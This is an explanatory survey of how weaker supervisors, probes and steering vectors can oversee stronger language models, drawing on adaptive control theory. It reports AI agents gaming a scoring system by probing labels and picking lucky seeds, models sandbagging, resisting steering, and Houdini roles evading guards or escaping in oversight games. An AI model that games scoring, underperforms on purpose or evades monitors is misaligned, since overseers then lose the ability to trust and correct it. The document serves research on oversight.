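For reasoning tasks, the steps a teacher writes down can matter more than its answers. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports these scores for DeepSeek models on GSM8K, the primary-school maths problems, and MATH, a harder set:

| Labels | Weak model | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
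|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, worked solutions | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 0.07 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 23.8% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 0.36 |
| GSM8K, answers only | 14.6% | 13.6% | 30.9% | −0.06 |

When the labels contained only answers, the student did worse than its teacher. A wrong answer by itself teaches nothing useful, but the reasoning that led to it may still contain sound steps. One version of the method in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) therefore trains the student on all of a weak teacher's reasoning, even when it ends in a wrong answer.

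The student also needs the right prior training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments that used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters under three kinds of weak supervision. The model learned substantially only if it had first trained on explicit reasoning. To succeed under all three kinds, it also needed extra pretraining on material from the subject.

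Another approach is to discard doubtful labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether its answer was correct. This is in effect a probe on the supervisor. They then trained the student only on the labels with the highest scores. Their teacher, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 52.6% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter student:

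| Training | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.4% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 86.0% |
| Weak labels chosen by the small network | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% |

These figures also show a weakness of PGR. The student was already far better than its teacher, so it had a PGR of 0.78 before any training and 0.97 with randomly chosen labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring progress from the untrained student's score. On that scale, random selection recovers 87% of the improvement that correct labels provide, and the small network's selection recovers 101%. However, the network needs correct labels from a related task, and its predictions got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

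### Safety properties

Good behaviour involves more than accuracy. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether fairness, robustness and privacy pass from a weak model to a strong one. Ordinary training on the weak model's labels passed on little of these properties. When they added penalties to the training of both models, fairness and robustness transferred much better, but privacy did not. The fairness penalty, for example, grew when a model's predictions depended on a protected attribute such as gender. Because this penalty also supervised the strong model directly, the result doesn't show that weak labels alone can make a strong model fair.

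Weak supervision can also counter sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together reliably restored the performance of models that researchers had trained to underperform in maths, science and programming.

According to a summary from MATS, a research programme, reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring, and fine-tuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker. Combining the two also failed when models could tell training from deployment, because they could perform well in training and then underperform again once deployed. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* adds that the tasks were short, and that underperformance that researchers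 train into a model may be easier to remove than the kind a model develops by itself.

### Automated research on the problem

In 2026, AI agents made rapid progress on one version of the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, tested on predicting which chat answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

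Some of the agents' methods resemble the theory. One, with a PGR of 0.75, scores each example by how well its weak label matches those of its neighbours in the student's representation, then trains on the best-scoring half. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example and combines this estimate with the student's own predictions.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method works in general. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting methods that suited the test data. Some also cheated by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that scored best, and some by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the correct labels.

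Tests on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a point, which could have been chance.

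### Estimating oversight from games

In most of these experiments, the student isn't resisting. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a weaker model could oversee a stronger one that is trying to evade it. In the study, language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it.

| Game | Guard's task | Houdini's task | Estimated success of oversight |
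|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side is right | Argue for an assigned side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden player | Stay hidden and eliminate the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Insert it without detection | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Gain trust and escape | 9.4% |

The percentages are for a Houdini 400 points above the Guard on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that uses Elo ratings, as chess does. A 400-point gap means the lower-rated side should win about one contest in eleven. Engels and colleagues obtained the estimates in four steps:

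1. Play many pairings of models and record how often the Guard wins.
2. Convert the results into game ratings, with separate ratings for each model as Guard ($E_G$) and as Houdini ($E_H$). The Guard's chance of winning is then $p = 1/(1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400})$.
3. Fit lines that show how the game ratings rise with a model's general rating.
4. Use the lines to calculate the chance of success across a 400-point general gap, either directly or through a chain of intermediate models.

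In a chain, a Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the game favours Guards by 400 points when both sides are equally capable, and game ratings rise point for point with general ratings. Against a Houdini 400 points stronger, the advantage disappears and the Guard wins 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each Guard keeps a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time, so both win 58% of the time. With three equal steps, all the Guards win 56% of the time. If the game favours neither side, the chance of success is 9% with one step and 6% with two, so a chain lowers it. The table shows the estimates for the best number of steps.

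The result for debate is weaker than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The lines also differ in slope, because extra ability helped some roles more than others. In debate, stronger models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped Houdinis more than Guards, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

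These are rough estimates for models of the GPT-4o generation. Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive, and a model with a deceptive aim of its own might behave differently. They also assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that the steps in a chain are independent, which would be false if two Guards had the same blind spot. Their calculation also leaves out training. They counted a model as trustworthy once its Guard had won, but a real supervisor would still have to turn the misconduct it detected into labels that change the stronger model's behaviour.

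### Supplying the judgement or borrowing it

A probe also learns from labels, but it uses them only to find a pattern in a representation the large model has already built. A weak supervisor has to judge each example with its own abilities. If it can't follow a proof, its label is a guess, while a probe might still detect a flaw in the proof if the stronger model's activations represent it. The supervisor's advantage is that it doesn't depend on those activations. For example, if it runs a program and finds that it deletes a file, it can label the program harmful.

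Weak-to-strong training also relies on the large model, since the student improves on its teacher by using its own representations. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on correct labels for several language tasks and got an average accuracy of 72%. Accuracy rose to 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probes the same way, so fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. A model fine-tuned on correct labels reached 82%.

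One of the automated researchers' methods, which had a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations for a direction that gives consistent verdicts when the two answers in a comparison swap places. This search requires no labels. The weak labels then determine which end of the direction represents the better answer. A supervisor that is right only slightly more than half the time can make that choice, as long as its errors are unrelated to the probe's. The method also uses the weak labels to train the student, giving more weight to those that agree with the probe. But a consistent direction may not represent quality. A direction for length would also give consistent verdicts, and if the supervisor tended to prefer longer answers, its labels would mark the longer answer as the better one.

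## What changes when the large model learns or reacts to its controller?

Most guarantees for a small controller assume that the rules governing the system it controls stay the same. For a language model those rules may change, because developers retrain it and it sometimes reacts to steering. The controller could adjust itself as the model changes, but engineers found in the 1980s that a self-adjusting controller can destabilise a system that a fixed controller would have kept stable.

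### The Rohrs counterexample

An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs, so its designer doesn't need an exact model of the plant (the system being controlled). By 1980, engineers had proved that several such controllers were stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed that these controllers could become unstable when the plant had fast dynamics that the controller's model left out. They first presented this result at a conference in 1982.

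Their example plant is

$$G(s) = \frac{2}{s+1} \cdot \frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

The controller's model contains only the first factor. The second describes a part of the plant whose motion dies out about fifteen times as fast. The controller sends the command $u = k_r r - Ky$, where $r$ is the target, $y$ is the sensor reading and $K$ is the strength of the feedback. It also simulates a reference model, which responds to the target as the designer would like the plant to. The error $e$ is the reading minus the reference model's output, and the controller adjusts its two settings by

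$$\dot K = y\,e, \qquad \dot k_r = -r\,e$$

If $K$ stays constant, the controller's model is stable for every positive $K$. The full plant becomes unstable when $K$ exceeds 17.

In one simulation, the target was zero and a constant disturbance added 3 to the sensor reading, $y$. The error therefore equals the reading, so $K$ grows at the rate $y^2$ and can never fall. Stronger feedback shrinks the reading to $3/(1+2K)$, which is 1.3 at the starting $K$ of 0.65 and 0.14 when $K$ is 10, but never reaches zero. By this formula, $K$ passes 17 after roughly 800 seconds. The simulated output settled for a long time before the system became unstable. A disturbance one tenth as large would take a hundred times as long to have the same effect.

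Rohrs and colleagues also held the target at 2 and added a disturbance of $0.5\sin 8t$. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but $K$ drifted upward, and the system became unstable after several minutes. A disturbance of the same size at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the full plant delays signals by 180 degrees, made the system unstable in little more than a minute.

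The adaptation rule causes the drift by multiplying the error by the reading and adding up the products. If both contain an oscillation at the same frequency, their product usually has a constant part, because $\sin^2$ averages one half, and this constant part makes the total grow without limit. A small error can therefore eventually produce feedback of any strength. The small-gain theorem can't rule out instability here, because it needs a finite limit on how much each part of the loop amplifies a signal. The earlier stability proofs avoided the problem by assuming that the designer knew how quickly the plant's response falls off at high frequencies, but the unmodeled part changes that rate.

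### Replies to the counterexample

In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) had concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence, because instability could result "with high probability". The 1985 version limits this warning to plants with unmodeled dynamics. It recommends adaptive control only where engineers can guarantee stability in some other way, such as by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

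Karl Johan Åström, a pioneer of adaptive control, gave a different explanation in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. He argued that the controller adjusts two settings, but a constant target provides only enough information to determine one. In the example, the plant settles at the target whenever $k_r = K + 0.5$, so $K = 1$ and $k_r = 1.5$ produce the same steady output as $K = 10$ and $k_r = 10.5$. A small disturbance can push the controller from one pair toward the other.

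Åström's remedy is a target that varies slowly but strongly enough to determine both settings. If the designer can't choose the target, the controller can add small test signals, or stop adapting when the data are uninformative. Rohrs and colleagues accept that test signals can help, but warn that the system may then tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. The signals must also be mainly low-frequency, since high-frequency ones can cause the instability they are meant to prevent.

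Later designs put a hard limit on the settings. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, proved in 2011 that such a controller keeps all signals bounded from any starting state, provided that

$$4\,\beta_m\,\beta_\eta\,\theta_{\max}\,\lambda_{\max} < 1$$

Here $\beta_\eta$ is large if the controller's commands strongly excite the unmodeled part and that part is slow to settle, while $\beta_m$ is large if the unmodeled part strongly affects the plant and the reference model is slow to settle. The limit on the settings is $\theta_{\max}$, and the actuator's maximum strength is $\lambda_{\max}$. Doubling the limit on the settings therefore halves the permitted value of $\beta_\eta$.

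In Rohrs's example, a limit of 10 would stop $K$ well below 17. That alone doesn't prove stability, because a system can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable when the settings keep changing. The inequality covers changing settings, but only if the plant is linear, the controller measures every state variable, and the designer knows a range that contains the ideal settings. If the plant's input is delayed, the inequality also essentially requires the plant to be stable without control.

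A later theorem in Hussain's (2019) *Robust Adaptive Control w/ applications in flight control* gives computable robustness margins for adaptive systems, again for linear plants with every state variable measured. She notes that the usual gain and phase margins aren't defined while a controller is adapting. Every state variable in a language model can be measured, but the model isn't linear, and nobody has established a range that contains the ideal steering settings for every prompt.

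### Probes and steering vectors after an update

A probe is fitted to the activations of one version of a model, so it may stop working when fine-tuning changes those activations. Tsatsos (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, a chat model and a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos trained probes on the base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to the successors.

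The probes kept nearly all their accuracy. On the main set of prompts, their AUROC started between 0.88 and 0.93, and the changes ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set, from different sources, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

This happened even though the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If a direction turns by 30 degrees and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps $\cos 30°$, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.92 would fall only to 0.89. In the models that imitated DeepSeek-R1, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, more than expected from the angles. Part of the turn may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

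False alarms changed more. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful when used on the base models, and 38–68% when used on the models that imitated DeepSeek-R1. AUROC can miss this change because it doesn't depend on a threshold. A developer who reuses a probe should therefore recalibrate its threshold even if the probe still ranks requests correctly.

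Retraining the probe may not restore its accuracy either. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how well probes could decode a text's authorship. At the text's own tokens, probes transferred between the base model and the finished model with little loss. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the finished model did worse than those trained on the base model in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. After an update, a developer may therefore have to move the probe to different tokens as well as retrain it.

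Steering vectors seem to transfer less completely, though the measures aren't directly comparable. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning usually still helped when moved to another model in the same family. Vectors from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the base version 28% of the gain it got from its own vectors. The share was higher for some Qwen models, at 74% in one case. Steering vectors may transfer less completely because, unlike probes, they also depend on the later layers.

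These results all concern models that share a common ancestor. According to Tsatsos, an Anthropic study found that simple directions for detecting hidden triggers generalised well only between models with the same base. A developer who replaces a model with one trained from scratch will probably need to build new components.

### Models that notice an injected concept

A language model can also react to steering while it runs, without any change to its weights. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Anthropic's tests of whether its models could report being steered. The researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. In some trials they added a steering vector for a concept, and in others nothing.

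At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept about 20% of the time. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, so their true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%. The model often reported the injection at the start of its answer, before it had written any steered text from which it could have inferred the concept. The researchers describe the ability as highly unreliable. The two most capable models they tested did best, and both are now more than a year old, so current models may do better.

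Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the same ability in open models and studied where it comes from. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The model could tell the difference only after further training. In OLMo-3.1-32B, this ability emerged when developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but not when they trained it to copy example answers.

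Small changes greatly increased the detection rate:

| Gemma3-27B, instruction-tuned | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 10.8% | 0% |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Macar and colleagues suggest that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having internal states. Adding one trained vector raised the model's detection of steering by 75 percentage points on new concepts, without noticeably more false alarms. So a low detection rate in one version of a model is weak evidence that the next version won't detect steering.

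Developers can also directly train a model to detect steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes a model that learned this through fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. In the original model, injected vectors already affected downstream activations in predictable ways, and fine-tuning seems to have redirected this pathway so that it triggered a report of steering.

It is less clear that models recognise what researchers injected. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept, and tended to guess common, concrete ones. *Introspection or entropy?*, a sceptical re-examination, accepts that models' reports can be both accurate and dependent on their internal states, but only in limited cases. Whether this counts as introspection matters little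 for control. If a model's output depends on whether it has detected steering, the designer has to include that reaction in the description of the plant (the system being controlled).

### Models that correct themselves while steered

A model's detection of steering affects the controller only if the model then behaves differently. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues looked for cases where a model recovers from steering in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate probabilities, while steering them toward an unrelated concept, such as body positions. For each concept, they chose a steering strength that usually pulled the model's first attempt off topic but left the text coherent.

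While being steered, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and began again. It restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved its answer in 3.8%. In four smaller models, fewer than 1% of answers improved this way. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. The count included only explicit restarts, so it would exclude cases where a model returned to the subject without saying so.

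The model may have noticed its mistake by reading its own text. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave off-topic openings from steered answers to the same model without steering. It tried to correct itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering, so the text alone was enough to trigger an attempt. About 95% of these attempts succeeded, compared with only about half under steering.

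A second control measured how well the steered model stayed on topic after different openings. On a 100-point scale, relevance was 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the model's particular wording or from internal mechanisms that help it resist steering.

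There is some evidence that internal mechanisms contribute to these corrections. The researchers identified 26 features in the model's activations that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting them to zero lowered the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. The effect is modest, so these features explain at most part of the corrections.

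Adding a sentence to the prompt had a much larger effect. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the rate of successful corrections rose to 14.8%. The prompt acts like a second controller that keeps the model on the original question and counteracts the steering vector. Such resistance could protect a model against malicious steering, but it could also weaken a safety intervention. McKenzie and colleagues tested only irrelevant concepts, so it isn't known how often models resist steering toward honesty or away from harmful content.

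### Robustness margins when the plant reacts

An ordinary robustness margin covers a set of possible model errors that the engineer specifies before choosing a controller. These errors can respond to the controller's commands. In the spillover example, the ignored variable moved whenever the controller acted, but the strength of its response, $b$, was the same for every controller. If installing a different controller changes $b$, a margin calculated from the old value no longer applies.

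Take the earlier example in which steering is $m$ times as effective as the designer expects, but let the controller remove only a share $k$ of the gap at each step. Each correction then multiplies the gap by $1 - km$. Suppose also that the model counteracts stronger steering more, so that $m = 1 - 2k$:

| Share $k$ | Effectiveness $m$ | Gap after one correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 times as large |
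| 0.5 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.375 times as large |

A designer who tests the controller at $k = 0.25$ will measure $m = 0.5$. The controller stops working at $k = 0.5$ and makes the gap grow at anything above that, whereas any $k$ below 4 would be safe if $m$ stayed at 0.5.

A worst-case analysis of such a plant needs a separate set of possible errors for each controller. If $D(K)$ is the set of ways the plant might behave once controller $K$ is in place, the designer has to prove that

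$$K \text{ is stable with every } \Delta \in D(K)$$

Designers can't establish this set by testing the model without the controller or with a weaker one. They would also need a limit on how far the model might change after the tests, through further training or during a long conversation.

Matsutani and colleagues solve part of this problem. In their theorem, the controller's commands drive the unmodeled part of the system, so the proof can't bound that part's effect in advance and has to bound the controller and the unmodeled part together. But the theorem still assumes that the unmodeled part follows fixed linear equations, and retraining a language model changes its equations. Training can also favour activity that a monitor doesn't detect, so that the monitor's readings improve while the model's behaviour does not.

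### Alignment as continual feedback

If a controller's description of the model becomes outdated, one answer is to keep measuring and correcting. *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, a 2025 essay, argues for this approach in systems that keep learning, including those capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system repeatedly builds better versions of itself. It compares conventional alignment plans to launching a rocket at exactly the right angle and hoping it reaches Mars. Tiny errors at launch would become enormous along the way, so real spacecraft correct their course as they travel. Similarly, developers wouldn't need to give an AI system perfect values at the start if they could keep correcting small deviations.

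According to the essay, developers need sensors that detect most kinds of misalignment, a way to measure distance from a target, and interventions that reliably push in the right direction. Delays must be much shorter than the time the system takes to change. The essay suggests that developers could pause after each round of self-improvement to test and correct the system, which isn't possible with a rocket in flight.

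Commenters on the essay questioned whether the target and the sensors exist. One argued that people have only a vague idea of the target and no reliable way to tell how close a model is to it. With a reliable measurement, the commenter added, developers could train the model until it reached the target and wouldn't need control theory. The objection about measurement is sound, but developers could still need control theory after training, because a system that keeps learning could drift away from the target.

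*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides some evidence that re-estimating probes helps. The researchers guided a model's training with either fixed probes or probes they updated after every change to the model. The fixed probes stopped tracking harmfulness as the model changed, while the updated ones continued to track it. With updated probes, Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, with almost no loss of general ability. New linear probes trained afterwards still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

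The results were worse for harmfulness. The trained models gave fewer harmful answers but almost never refused. Instead, they often treated a harmful request as a harmless one or produced disrupted text, because the probes specified what to avoid but not what to say instead. The researchers also reused the same labelled examples for every probe update. A probe updated this way learns how the changed model represents those examples, which may not include new kinds of misconduct.

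Continual re-estimation is also an adaptive loop. The controller changes the model, the changed model supplies the data for the next estimate, and that estimate determines the next change. As in Rohrs's simulations, a monitored quantity can look steady while something else drifts. Suppose a developer resets a probe's threshold after every update so that it flags 1% of requests. Out of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the probe might catch 95 of the harmful ones at first and only 60 after several updates. It would flag 10,000 requests both times, so the alarm rate would not reveal the decline.

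The engineering remedies suggest some precautions. Following Åström, the developer could test the probe on fresh labelled examples of harmful requests before each update, and leave the probe unchanged when there are too few examples to justify a change. Following Matsutani and colleagues, they could limit how far the probe may move from a version people have checked. Pausing between updates lets the developer test one fixed controller on one fixed model, although small errors could still build up over many updates. For Rohrs's plant, an engineer can calculate that a constant feedback strength must stay below 17, but there is no comparable figure for how far a probe or steering vector can safely move.
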